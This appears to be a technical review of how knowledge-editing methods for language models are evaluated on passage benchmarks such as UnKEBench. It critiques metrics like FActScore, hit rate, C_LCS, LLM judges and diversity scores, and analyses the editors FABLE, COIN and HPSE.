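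One study tested 13 unedited models on factual and mathematical questions, always choosing the most probable next token to avoid random variation. Rewording typically changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Yet for up to 23 percent of questions, the model's result with the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3 percent with the original wording and 52.7 percent when each question was scored by its most common result. But those two results differed for 16.5 percent of the questions, and almost 31 percent of the questions got mixed results across their wordings.

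The factual tests behind these rates grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal also counts as a mismatch. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8 percent, but its accuracy was only 9.1 percent before the rewording and 6.8 percent after. At most 15.9 percent of the questions, the sum of the two accuracies, can have moved into or out of the correct category, so at least 5.9 percent switched between incorrect and not attempted. Knowledge from ordinary training is still clearly sensitive to wording, so the edit may not be the cause of every inconsistency in an edited model.

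A passage score is a matter of degree, so strict accuracy would need a cut-off for what counts as a successful recitation. Taking the lowest score among the wordings avoids this. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) did so for an unedited Llama-2-70B-chat and varied the number of wordings:

| Number of wordings | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
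| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 54.11 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

These scores are averages over every possible selection of wordings, so the mean stays at 29.18 regardless of how many wordings are used. The lowest score falls by two thirds as wordings are added. Most of that drop comes with the first five, and the study used ten per question. The lowest score is still falling slowly at eleven, so worst-case scores are comparable only when they come from the same number of wordings.

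Ten rewordings would be practical for passages. In Jiang and colleagues' timings, an edit with UnKE takes about 23 seconds, and each further question needs only one more answer from the edited model. Writing the rewordings also takes little effort. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to produce five rewordings for each of almost 54,000 benchmark questions, and the model refused in only 31 cases.

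Asking a language model for more rewordings at once does not necessarily make them more varied. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) tested the hypothesis that it would, using prompts that requested two, five or ten rewordings. The number requested made no significant difference, and the average similarity to the original stayed between 0.85 and 0.95.

Faghih and colleagues limit how many words two questions can share. They divide the number of shared words by the length of the shorter question and keep only rewordings that score below 0.8. UnKEBench has no such limit, but adding this one would change little. The two questions about John Mayne's journalism would pass, with seven of the shorter question's ten words shared, and so would the two about George Rankin's occupation, with three of six. The instruction to introduce *The Firm* shares half of its words with the original test question, the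 same proportion as the Rankin pair, but asks for something different. A hard test therefore needs to vary what the question asks for and how it names the subject, as well as its wording.

Rewordings that differ more from the original question are more likely to change its meaning, so someone has to check them. For *State of What Art?* (2024), human annotators reviewed about 5,000 automatic rewordings of task instructions and accepted 90 percent on one benchmark and 84 percent on another. A few faulty rewordings have little effect on an average score but can greatly lower a worst-case score. If each rewording has a one in ten chance of being faulty, only about 35 percent of sets of ten will have no faulty rewordings. In the other sets, the lowest score may come from a faulty rewording instead of a bad edit.

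## How is coverage of single facts scored?

Recall and paraphrase generalisation compare one long answer with one long passage, but fact coverage needs a smaller unit. Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries had already faced this problem. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, people read several human summaries of the same text and list the separate pieces of information in them. Each piece's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of the pieces it expresses, divided by the highest total that a summary with that many pieces could reach. In later metrics, a program writes questions about the source text or a human summary, and the new summary scores well if another program can use it to answer them. The sub-questions in UnKEBench work in a similar way, except that the edited model has to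 answer them without being given the text.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied the idea of small content units to text that a language model writes freely. They asked three models for biographies of 183 people and scored each biography in three steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, made a first split and people corrected it.
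2. Have other people check each claim against the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
3. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

For an answer y with the list of claims A and a reference source C, this is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [1 if C supports the claim, 0 if not]

where the sum runs over the claims in A. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answered. Irrelevant claims stay in the total, so they lower the score.

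Whole sentences would be easier to count, but they are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The definition assumes that all claims matter equally, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether it supports a claim. A single edit passage meets the last two assumptions better than Wikipedia does, because it is short and usually consistent. Equal weight is harder to defend for a counterfactual passage, where one claim may be the whole reason for the edit.

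The score also depends on how finely one splits the text into claims. Suppose an edited model generates a sentence describing Mitch McDeere as a young lawyer who joins a law firm in Nashville, but in the passage about *The Firm*, the law firm is in Memphis. The sentence scores 0 if it is treated as one claim, but 75 if it is split into four (he is a lawyer, he is young, he joins a law firm, the firm is in Nashville).

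### One true sentence scores 100

FActScore measures precision, so omissions don't lower the score. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that gets its facts right but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

The effect is easy to see with the five facts that the sub-questions about *The Firm* cover:

| Answer | Supported claims | FActScore | Facts covered |
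|---|---|---|---|
| Names the author and stops | 1 of 1 | 100 | 1 of 5 |
| Gives all five facts, but with the year 1981 | 4 of 5 | 80 | 4 of 5 |
| Says it has no information about the book | None made | Left out | 0 of 5 |

The first answer scores higher than the second, even though it omits four facts and the second has only one mistake. To measure coverage, one would have to reverse the procedure, splitting the passage into claims and checking each against the answer. Min and colleagues left recall to later work and recommended publishing the average number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

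The treatment of refusals can change a score substantially. ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the biography prompts, and its score of 58.3 leaves those out. Counting them as zero would lower it to 50.0. The problem could be worse with edited models, because a refusal is a typical sign that the edit failed. In the hybrid-policy paper of August 2026, Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model edited with MEMIT is asked about a songwriter from its edit passage and answers that it isn't aware of any such information. An evaluation that drops answers like this one leaves the worst failures out of the average. Liu and colleagues don't say in their description of the metric how they treated refusals.

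### Two different scores under the name FActScore

Papers on passage editing use the name FActScore for at least two measurements. Deng and colleagues apply "FactScore" to the model's short answers to sub-questions. Liu and colleagues apply FActScore to the model's long answer about the whole passage and call the result joint recall. They score the answers to sub-questions separately with a yes-or-no judge.

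The first paper reports a FactScore of 42.49 for UnKE on Llama-2, measured on sub-questions. The hybrid-policy paper reports 41.6 on Llama-3.1, but measured on passage answers, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The hybrid-policy paper's judge score for sub-questions, 38.5, corresponds more closely to the 42.49.

Deng and colleagues give no formula for their version. They liken it to the accuracy scores of triple benchmarks, which suggests that it is the share of sub-questions the model answered correctly. But one could also split each short answer into claims, as in the original method, and the score would then depend on which text the claims are checked against. For example, if the model is asked how long George Rankin has been in politics and replies that he supports environmental protection, the reply scores 100 against the passage, which supports it, but zero against the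 expected answer, "over a decade". If the model says that he has been a city council member and a mayor, the claim method gives it 50 because half of the answer is right, while a yes-or-no marker would probably give it zero.

Sub-questions only sample the passage, however they are scored. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained roughly one claim for every four words. At that rate, the 85 words about Rankin hold about 20 claims, but the four sub-questions that Deng and colleagues print cover only about six of them. None asks how many terms he served on the council. The sampling is denser for *The Firm*, with five sub-questions for perhaps 15 claims. A coverage score of 100 would therefore mean only that the model answered every question in the sample, which is skewed towards facts that gpt-3.5-turbo could easily turn into questions.

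### Matching strings

The easiest way to mark a short answer is to have a program compare it with the expected answer. Several studies use ROUGE-L for this, with the expected answer as the reference instead of the passage. As the John Grisham example showed, the F1 version mostly penalises models for answering in full sentences.

In *FABLE*, Wang and colleagues added two measures that ignore the length of the output. The first is the hit rate. In the appendix, they define it as the share of key phrases that occur word for word in the output, but in the main text they describe a stricter test, which an answer passes only if it contains all the key phrases.

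An answer with only one of Rankin's two offices scores 0.5 under the formula and 0 under the strict rule. The published scores presumably follow the formula, so a reader who takes them as the share of fully correct answers would overestimate the editors.

Exact matching rejects correct answers that use different words. The key phrase for the length of Rankin's career is "over a decade". If the model writes that he has been in politics for more than ten years, a human marker would accept the answer, but the hit rate is zero. Exact matching can also accept wrong answers. The formula tests whether the key phrase is a substring of the output, so if it compares characters, an answer naming Nigeria would count as a hit for "Niger". "John Grisham did not write The Firm" is a hit for "John Grisham" whether the formula compares characters or words.

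The second measure, C_LCS, gives partial credit. It takes the longest common subsequence of words, as ROUGE-L does, and divides its length by the number of words in the expected answer:

C_LCS = LCS(expected answer, output) ÷ (words in the expected answer)

Wang and colleagues illustrate the score with the expected answer "North Island of New Zealand" and the output "North of Zealand". The output contains three of the expected answer's five words, "North", "of" and "Zealand", in the same order, so it scores 3/5. The output "South Island of New Zealand" names the wrong island, but it scores higher than the garbled right answer, at 4/5, because it shares four words with the expected answer.

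A long recitation scores even higher. Suppose the model answers the question about Rankin's positions by reciting all 85 words of the passage. The passage mentions his two terms as a "city council member" and then, after the word "and", his election as "state representative". All six words of the expected answer appear in the right order, so C_LCS is 6/6. The hit rate is also perfect, because both key phrases appear intact. The score is low only on a measure that takes length into account, such as ROUGE-L F1, which is 12/91, or 0.13.

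C_LCS is the recall version of ROUGE-L under a new name. Wang and colleagues also report a ROUGE-L score that is clearly different, so it must be F1 or precision, and comparing the two scores can reveal recitation. A recitation that contains the answer has a C_LCS near 1 and a ROUGE-L near 0.1, a difference of about 90 points on a 100-point scale. For UnKE on Llama3 and the UnKEBench questions, the averages are 37.13 and 27.15, a difference of about 10 points. At most about one answer in nine can therefore have been a full recitation, unless many other answers were too short, which would pull the difference the other way.

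C_LCS also has a higher baseline than hit rate. Before any edit, Llama3 had a C_LCS of 17.50 on these questions and a hit rate of 5.00. Some of that C_LCS will come from partly correct answers, but matching words such as "of" or "and" also raises the score, and a longer output is more likely to contain them.

### A second model as the marker

A good language model can match "more than ten years" to "over a decade", so Liu and colleagues use Google's gemini-2.5-flash to mark the answers to sub-questions. It receives each sub-question with the expected fact and the edited model's answer. It must output 1 if the answer "states or clearly entails that expected fact" and 0 otherwise, followed by a one-sentence explanation. The score is the share of answers marked 1.

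The passages are often false on purpose, so the marking prompt includes a warning that the expected fact may contradict the real world. Without this warning, a judge relying on its own knowledge might reject "Iveco" and accept "Apple" when the expected fact is that Iveco makes the iPhone 5. The judge must not mark an answer down for being false in the real world, or give credit for a true statement that isn't the expected fact.

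This rule is clear for Iveco but less so for *The Firm*, where the expected genre is "suspense and mystery". If the edited model says "legal thriller", one judge might accept it because a thriller entails suspense, while another might reject it because mystery is missing. There are no half marks, so small differences in how judges read "clearly entails" can change the score by a full mark per question.

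Two details of the prompts could also affect the marks. The judge for sub-questions writes its mark before its explanation. Since a language model generates text from left to right, the explanation can't inform the mark unless the judge has already reasoned elsewhere. The prompt for checking claims in passage answers is better in this respect, because it tells the judge to think briefly about each claim first. But it only tells the judge to answer from the given context, without the warning about counterfactual facts. A judge might therefore approve a claim about Grisham that is true in the real world but absent from the passage, which would give an editor credit for knowledge the model already had.

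### When every question gets the same answer

The judge's rule has the same gap as the hit rate and C_LCS, because a recited passage states the expected fact. Liu and colleagues allow the model up to 200 new tokens per answer, enough for a typical UnKEBench passage. In one of their examples, models edited with LoRA, COIN and AnyEdit are asked which popular artists Elvin Penner, the songwriter mentioned above, has written hits for. All three begin to recite the passage about him, which names Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran in its second sentence. Liu and colleagues mark these answers as failures, but the judge's rule would count them as successes.

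To expose this behaviour, they add a diversity score. It builds on Self-BLEU, which treats each of a model's answers as the output and its other answers as the references. With m sub-questions for a passage and answers y₁ to yₘ,

diversity = 1 − (1/m) × Σᵢ BLEU(yᵢ, all the other answers)

The diversity score is averaged over the passages. A model that recites the same text in response to all five questions about *The Firm* has a BLEU of 1 every time, so its diversity is 0. Five answers with little wording in common give a diversity close to 1, or close to 100 on the scale used in the published tables.

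The diversity score detects repetitive answers, which the judge can mark as correct. On Llama-3.1, the judge marked 73.4 percent of COIN's answers to the sub-questions correct, by far the most of any existing editor, but COIN's diversity was only 17.4, so most of its answers must have been nearly the same text.

However, a high diversity score doesn't show that a model's answers are right, since wrong answers can differ from each other just as much. MEMIT scored 88.3 on Qwen2.5 while answering 15.3 percent of the sub-questions correctly. Right answers can also lower the score by sharing words. "The author of The Firm is John Grisham" and "The genre of The Firm is suspense and mystery" have several words in common, so a model that answers everything correctly in full sentences won't reach 100. Very short answers can raise the score even when they are identical. A model that replies "John Grisham"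 to all five questions gets perfect diversity, because its answers contain no runs of three or four words and an unsmoothed BLEU is therefore zero.

It is therefore a mistake to average diversity with the other scores, as Liu and colleagues do for their overall result on UnKEBench. These are two editors after 100 successive edits to Qwen2.5:

| Editor | Passage answers | Sub-questions | Diversity | Average |
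|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.7 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| AnyEdit | 2.6 | 7.4 | 82.4 | 30.8 |

The model edited with AlphaEdit gets almost nothing right but still has the higher average. The same happens among editors that work. On Llama-3.1 after a single edit, FT-M trained with the paper's own method, HPSE, answers 52.1 percent of the sub-questions, 21 points fewer than COIN, but has the higher average, 61.9 to 59.4.

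Whether COIN should lose that comparison depends on what one wants to know. A user who asked about Taylor Swift and got a paragraph containing her name has the answer, but has to read more to find it. The recitation is poor evidence that the model can pick out the fact, though, and a model that can't pick it out may also be unable to use it to answer a further question. It would be clearer to report the percentage of answers that contain the fact and the percentage that do so within, say, 30 words. The second percentage doesn't require comparing answers, so it would also reflect one recitation among four good replies.

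### How far can one trust a judge?

Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, tested four open models as judges on the human-labelled biographies from the original FActScore study. Each judge received a claim with retrieved Wikipedia passages and decided whether the claim was true. The table gives the resulting FActScores for the three models that wrote the biographies. The last row is a baseline from Min and colleagues, a judge that decides at random.

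| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |
| Random | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The judges' scores differ from the human score by 0.3 to 24.6 points. Gemma and Llama 3.1 are the closest overall. Olmo's scores are always too high, and its score for InstructGPT is further from the human score than the random judge's.

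All four judges put the three models in the right order, but all of them shrink the distance between the best and the worst. By the human labels PerplexityAI is 29.0 points ahead of InstructGPT. Gemma makes it 18.5 and Qwen 9.8. Some shrinkage is what one should expect from any imperfect judge. Suppose it accepts a share t of the claims that are really supported and a share u of those that aren't. If the true score is s, the judge reports

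s′ = t × s + u × (1 − s) = u + (t − u) × s

With t = 0.9 and u = 0.2, a true score of 80 percent becomes 76 and a true score of 20 percent becomes 34. Good editors therefore look worse than they are, bad ones look better, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. The same arithmetic applies to a judge of sub-questions.

The formula also shows why Qwen's near-perfect result for InstructGPT doesn't make it a reliable judge. Its three scores are roughly what a judge would produce by accepting 62 percent of supported claims and 28 percent of unsupported ones. Such a judge would be wrong about roughly a third of InstructGPT's claims, but its mistakes in the two directions would almost cancel out. Lage and Ostermann measure error only as the difference between total scores, so they don't detect mistakes that cancel out. Min and colleagues found a related effect in 2023. ChatGPT judged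 single claims more accurately than a combination of methods did, but its errors were mostly unsupported claims that it accepted. The combination's errors were more balanced, so its total came closer to the human one for two of the three models.

FActScore's widely quoted error rate of under 2 percent holds only if one picks the best judge for each model after seeing the human labels. One judge was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

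Splitting the text into claims can also introduce errors. Lage and Ostermann used BERTScore to compare the claims that each open model extracted with the human-corrected ones. Gemma averaged about 0.87, Olmo about 0.86, Llama 3.1 0.81, and Qwen only 0.62, apparently because Qwen wrote out its reasoning along with the claims. The comparison uses the best match among the human claims, so it is a poor measure of how many claims a model failed to extract.

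In a fully automatic version, Olmo split the text into claims and Gemma checked them. This set-up was used to score ten models whose biographies Min and colleagues had published. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the original automatic scores, but it gave GPT-4 50.08, compared with 73.1 and 59.9 in the two original set-ups. It ranked the ten models in the same order as the first original set-up, while the second had put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. Judges of this quality can rank models that are far apart, but they can't settle a difference of two or three points, and scores from different judges aren't comparable.

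Passage editing is easier to judge in one respect, because the whole passage fits into the judge's prompt and nothing has to be retrieved. Gemini-2.5-flash may also be more accurate than the four open models. But Liu and colleagues describe their judge without comparing it with human decisions, so the rates at which it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers are unknown. Marking a few hundred answers by hand would give estimates of both rates, which could be used in the formula above to correct the published scores. Ideally the sample would include recitations and counterfactual answers, which the test on biographies didn't cover.

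Human labels aren't perfect either. Min and colleagues had two people label each biography in a tenth of the set, and the two agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on which model had written the text. Of 30 PerplexityAI claims that people had labelled unsupported, a closer check found that 3 were mislabelled.

Deng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.969 between their FactScore and human ratings of correctness. Three annotators rated 36 outputs per editor on a scale from 1 to 5, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the reported significance level is consistent with a correlation over just five points, one average for each of the five editors rated. Those editors ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect at recitation, so almost any sensible measure would put them in a similar order. The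 annotators also seem to have rated the answers about the whole passage, while the FactScore came from the sub-questions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a given sub-question was marked correctly.

### The measures side by side

The measures also differ widely in cost. Min and colleagues spent about $4 to have each biography checked by hand, mostly because each contained 26 to 41 claims and the annotators had to search Wikipedia. At that price, checking two answers for each of the 1,000 passages in UnKEBench would cost $8,000 for each editing method, though checking against a short passage should be quicker.

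| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 on short answers | Words in common with the expected answer, in order, relative to both lengths | Correct answers in other words or in full sentences | Almost nothing |
| Hit rate | Key phrases that occur word for word | Rewordings, denials, and whether the model singled out the fact | One round of phrase extraction by a model, reusable for every editor |
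| C_LCS | The share of the expected answer's words that occur in order | Errors of a single word, and recitation of the whole passage | Almost nothing |
| FActScore on the passage answer | The share of the answer's claims that the passage supports | Facts the answer leaves out | Model calls to split and check every answer, or about $4 per biography by hand |
| Yes-or-no judge on sub-questions | Answers that state the expected fact in any wording | Half-right answers, recitation, and the judge's own mistakes | Model calls for every set of answers, plus a hand-marked sample to estimate the error |
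| Diversity (1 − Self-BLEU) | How much a model's answers about one passage differ | Whether any of them is right | Almost nothing, once the answers exist |

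## Why can a model recite a passage and still miss its facts?

One UnKEBench passage describes a composer named Kathy Saltzman and says that the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra have performed her work. After an edit with UnKE, Qwen2.5-7B answers the edit question by reciting this passage, including the names of both orchestras. But when asked which groups have performed her work, it names the Los Angeles Philharmonic and the Boston Pops Orchestra. After an edit with MEMIT, the same model gives only a loose version of the passage but names both orchestras correctly. Wang and colleagues print these outputs in their paper on FABLE, an editor they designed to close the gap between reciting a passage and answering questions about its facts.

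### Good recitation, few facts

The table shows their results on UnKEBench passages. Recitation is the ROUGE-L score for the edit question, and the hit rate counts key phrases in the answers to the sub-questions.

| Editor | Llama3-8B: recitation | Llama3-8B: hit rate | Qwen2.5-7B: recitation | Qwen2.5-7B: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.69 | 5.00 | 23.74 | 3.93 |
| ROME | 40.00 | 9.53 | 39.19 | 8.52 |
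| MEMIT | 49.64 | 12.51 | 49.92 | 11.13 |
| UnKE | 93.39 | 20.55 | 90.24 | 12.86 |
| AnyEdit | 90.34 | 23.69 | 91.95 | 17.63 |
| FABLE | 97.78 | 53.31 | 97.35 | 31.35 |

On Qwen2.5, UnKE scores 40 points higher than MEMIT in recitation but less than two points higher in hit rate. On the CounterFact passages of AKEW, UnKE leads MEMIT in recitation, 89.76 to 51.43, but trails it in hit rate, 21.18 to 24.36. Exact matching probably makes all these hit rates too low, but that can't easily explain why UnKE has the lower hit rate on passages it recites better.

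FABLE has by far the highest hit rates, but it still misses almost half of the key phrases on Llama3 and more than two thirds on Qwen2.5. Its Qwen2.5 answer to the question about Saltzman correctly names the New York Philharmonic but then adds the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Wang and colleagues still present the case as a success.

### Is it the method or the training questions?

Wang and colleagues think the gap arises because editors such as UnKE link the edit question to the wording of the passage without storing the separate facts in the lower layers, which process the input first. FABLE therefore works in two stages. It first uses short question-answer pairs about the passage to change layers 4 to 6 so that each question leads to its answer. It then changes layer 7 so that the edit question produces the whole passage, with a penalty on any change to the hidden states of the short questions.

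FABLE thus differs from UnKE in two ways: it has another design, and it trains on question-answer pairs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues gave the same pairs to the older editors, and they also removed each stage of FABLE in turn. These are the results for Llama3 on UnKEBench:

| Version | Recitation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 93.39 | 20.55 |
| UnKE with the pairs | 92.12 | 54.11 |
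| AnyEdit | 90.34 | 23.69 |
| AnyEdit with the pairs | 17.71 | 41.31 |
| FABLE | 97.78 | 53.31 |
| FABLE without the first stage | 94.92 | 7.56 |
| FABLE without the second stage | 9.13 | 55.04 |

They conclude that the gains come mainly from FABLE's method rather than the added data. They write that the pairs slightly improve UnKE's scores on single facts but significantly impair its recitation. This is hard to reconcile with the numbers.

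Adding the pairs raised UnKE's hit rate by 33.6 points and lowered its ROUGE-L by 1.3. UnKE with the pairs has a slightly higher hit rate than FABLE, so the data alone can account for the whole gain in single facts. FABLE's design seems to help keep the recitation intact while the model learns the short answers. Its ROUGE-L is 5.7 points higher than that of UnKE with the pairs. Keeping the recitation intact isn't trivial, since AnyEdit's ROUGE-L fell to 17.71.

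The results for different layers don't support the storage explanation either. When FABLE's first stage changed only layer 3, the hit rate was 48.33. It was 52.07 with layer 4, 51.88 with layer 5 and 53.67 with layer 6. UnKE, which changes layer 7, reached 54.11 with the same pairs. The hit rate therefore rises slightly with deeper layers, whereas it would be expected to fall if single facts belonged in shallower layers than the passage.

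Without the first stage, the hit rate drops to 7.56, even though the remaining method is close to UnKE, which scores 20.55. The penalty in the second stage may explain the difference. After the first stage, the hidden states of the short questions lead to the right answers, and the penalty preserves those states. Without the first stage, the same penalty would keep the model close to its old answers. Wang and colleagues don't mention dropping the penalty for this test, so the low score may partly result from how they ran it, which would make it weaker evidence for the method.

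Without the second stage, FABLE has the opposite problem to UnKE, with a high hit rate but a recitation score below the unedited model's. The model has trained only on short answers and may well answer the edit question briefly too, so the low recitation score doesn't mean it has lost the passage's content. Copying eight words from an 85-word passage, for example, would give a ROUGE-L recall of 9 and an F1 of 17.

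### How close are the training questions to the test questions?

To make the training pairs, Wang and colleagues split each passage into sentences and drop the shortest ones. GPT-4o then writes questions about each remaining sentence until it can't come up with new ones, and answers them from the passage. Once the duplicates are removed, GPT-4o rewords each question until there are five times as many.

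GPT-4o also wrote the test questions for the AKEW passages, under nearly the same rules as the training questions. Both prompts forbid questions that begin with "Who" and phrases such as "in the sentence", and both discourage yes-or-no questions. The test questions for UnKEBench are older and come from gpt-3.5-turbo, so they should overlap somewhat less with the training questions. But the appendices don't describe any step that removes training questions that match test questions, and the paper's introduction says that the training pairs come from UnFine, the benchmark itself.

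Some overlap between training and test questions is almost unavoidable with passages this short. One sub-question about *The Firm* is when the book was published, and anyone who writes every possible question about the passage's first sentence will include it. A model trained on that question can then answer correctly without having learned anything from the passage.

Most of the benefit of training questions seems to come from having any question about a fact, rather than from wording it in several ways. With one wording of each question, FABLE's hit rate was already 46.90. Five wordings raised it to 53.31 and ten to 53.79, but ten also lowered the recitation score to 92.23.

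A fairer test would train on questions about some of the facts in a passage and test on the others. If the hit rate on the untrained facts also rose, training on the pairs would have taught the model more than the answers they contain. We can't tell from FABLE's published scores whether this happens. The method is also slow, taking about 357 seconds per edit on Llama3 compared with 34 for UnKE.

### Facts that depend on the words before them

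Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call context reliance. They studied models trained on a passage without any question, by predicting each token from all the tokens before it. In the passage about *The Firm*, "Memphis" is the 36th word, so the model learns to produce it after the 35 words that precede it, including the title, the author, the year and the lawyer's name. A user's question about where to find the law firm would contain almost none of those words.

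If this is right, facts late in a passage should be harder to recall than early ones, because more text comes before them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the CounterFact part of AKEW, with questions sorted by where the answer appears in the passage. They used ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaLoRA on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Scores fell from the first position to the last in every case, by up to 56.0 percent in ROUGE-L and 38.3 percent in embedding similarity. The paper calls the second measure "BERT Score", but its appendix lists the encoder as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so it is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. Scores fell less steeply on UnKEBench, perhaps because a language model sorted its questions and may have misplaced some.

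Position alone is weak evidence, since the late facts may be harder. For example, an AKEW passage about Marek Edelman opens with his occupation and closes with a vague remark about his legacy in London and around the world. In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer with and without the original preceding text in front of each question, after checking that this text didn't contain the answer. For late facts, the probability was low without the text and almost fully recovered with it. The questions and answers were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the change.

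Some of that recovery might also occur in a model that had not learned the passage, because a paragraph about a person makes certain statements easier to guess. Running the same comparison on the unedited model would show how much.

Training Llama3 for longer didn't remove the decline, which was still there after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and the extra steps sometimes lowered scores on ordinary questions. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones had steeper declines.

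### What the theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also prove that training can produce context reliance in a much simplified model, with one layer and a single training step on a single text. Nearly all the attention goes to two earlier tokens, one relevant (p) and one incidental (q). Each already has a few associations, none of them with the new answer.

The model predicts from a blend of p and q, so the training step associates the new answer with that blend. When both tokens are present, the new answer gets the full boost from training, and the old associations of p are diluted. Without q, the new answer keeps only the part of the boost that went to p, and p's old associations are no longer diluted.

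For example, if p and q get equal attention and the step size is 0.8, then under the theorem's assumptions the new answer scores about 0.80 when both tokens are present, compared with 0.50 for an old association of p. Without q, the new answer scores 0.57 and the old one 0.71, so the model returns to the old answer.

In this case, the result holds only if the step size is between 0.5 and 1. With a larger step, the new answer would score highest even without q. The theorem therefore shows that training can cause context reliance, but it doesn't show that context reliance is an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, as the paper claims. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what happens over many steps or in deeper networks.

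### COIN

Their remedy, COIN, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. At every token, the model makes one prediction from all the preceding text and another from only the last few tokens, five for instruction-tuned models and ten for the others. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions:

L = L(next token) + α × KL(prediction from full text ‖ prediction from last k tokens) + β × L(consistency)

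KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The consistency term protects the model's handling of ordinary text.

COIN reduced the fall in ROUGE-L between the first and last positions from 41.8 to 22.9 percent. That supports the explanation, since a penalty aimed at distant context should do little if distant context weren't the problem. On UnKEBench with Llama3, COIN also raised overall ROUGE-L recall for the sub-questions from 57.30 with plain fine-tuning to 64.60, and F1 from 36.00 to 44.48. The context penalty accounts for most of the gain in recall, which reached 63.64 with that penalty alone and only 58.80 with the consistency term alone.

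Just before "Memphis", a five-token window holds roughly "a prestigious law firm in", with no mention of the novel, so the penalty pushes the model to predict "Memphis" after those words on any subject. The consistency term and a small α should limit the damage, and Zhou and colleagues report that general language tests held up after a batch of 256 edits. However, Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of COIN left Llama-3.1 with an MMLU accuracy of 35.0 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for FT-M.

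Context reliance doesn't directly explain the failures of UnKE, which ties the passage to a question as well as to its own earlier words. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, UnKE barely improved on the unedited Llama3, with a ROUGE-L recall of 24.04 against 22.91. In Wang and colleagues' tests, UnKE more than doubled the unedited model's C_LCS, which is the same quantity as ROUGE-L recall. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues set aside five UnKEBench entries as worked examples for the prompt, and text in front of the question changes the hidden state that UnKE relies on.

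### Reciting as a way to reach the answer

A model that needs the preceding text to recall a fact can generate that text itself. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the passage says that the biologist Kalevi Kull was born in Florentia on May 16, 1952, and then mentions his birth certificate from the city hall. When asked for his date of birth, a fine-tuned Llama3 starts with the birth certificate and the city hall and never gives the date, while COIN gives it directly.

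When the model recites the passage from the beginning, it usually reaches the fact. The reimplemented COIN seems to have got its fact score of 73.4 on Llama-3.1 this way, since Liu and colleagues measured a diversity of only 17.4. The model can still depend on the passage to reach the facts, and COIN should remove that dependence.

The original COIN may be less prone to reciting whole passages than the reimplementation. Its precision and recall on Llama3 suggest answers about 1.6 times as long as the expected ones, which is too short for full recitations. The reimplementation lacked the extra training data and learned each passage from a bare "Introduce X" instruction. The worked examples in the original test may also have taught the model to answer briefly. Both versions would have to be run with the same prompts to know which of these differences matters.

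Liu and colleagues' method, HPSE, addresses the same dependence in a different way. As the edited model generates text, a copy with the passage in its prompt supplies any token that the copy is confident of and the edited model is about to get wrong. The edited model therefore trains on the new facts after its own words as well as after the passage's. On a subset of UnKEBench, HPSE raised LoRA's fact score on Qwen2.5 from 47.8 to 62.5. Leaving out the part of HPSE that trains on the passage raised the fact score further, to 67.1, and lowered the passage score by only one point.

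### Facts that don't combine

A model that can state each fact may still be unable to combine two of them. Liu and colleagues tested this with sets of two to four passages, each containing one false fact. In one set, the false facts are that Louis XV practised Christian Science and that Ibn Saud founded it. The edited model has to answer a question about each fact and then say who founded the religion that Louis XV practised.

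| Editor and model | Single facts | Combined facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Llama-3.1 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| FT-M, Llama-3.1 | 57.9 | 28.7 |
| COIN (reimplemented), Llama-3.1 | 75.7 | 12.0 |
| LoRA, Qwen2.5 | 73.3 | 32.0 |
| LoRA with HPSE, Qwen2.5 | 83.2 | 54.7 |

If COIN's model recalled each fact independently with a probability of 0.757 and combined them without error, it would get 57 percent of the two-fact questions right and 33 percent of the four-fact ones. It gets 12.0 percent right overall, and even that may overstate its ability, because MEMIT scores 5.3 percent while recalling almost no single facts. The test counts a set as solved if any of three wordings produces the expected name somewhere in the output, so some successes are probably luck.

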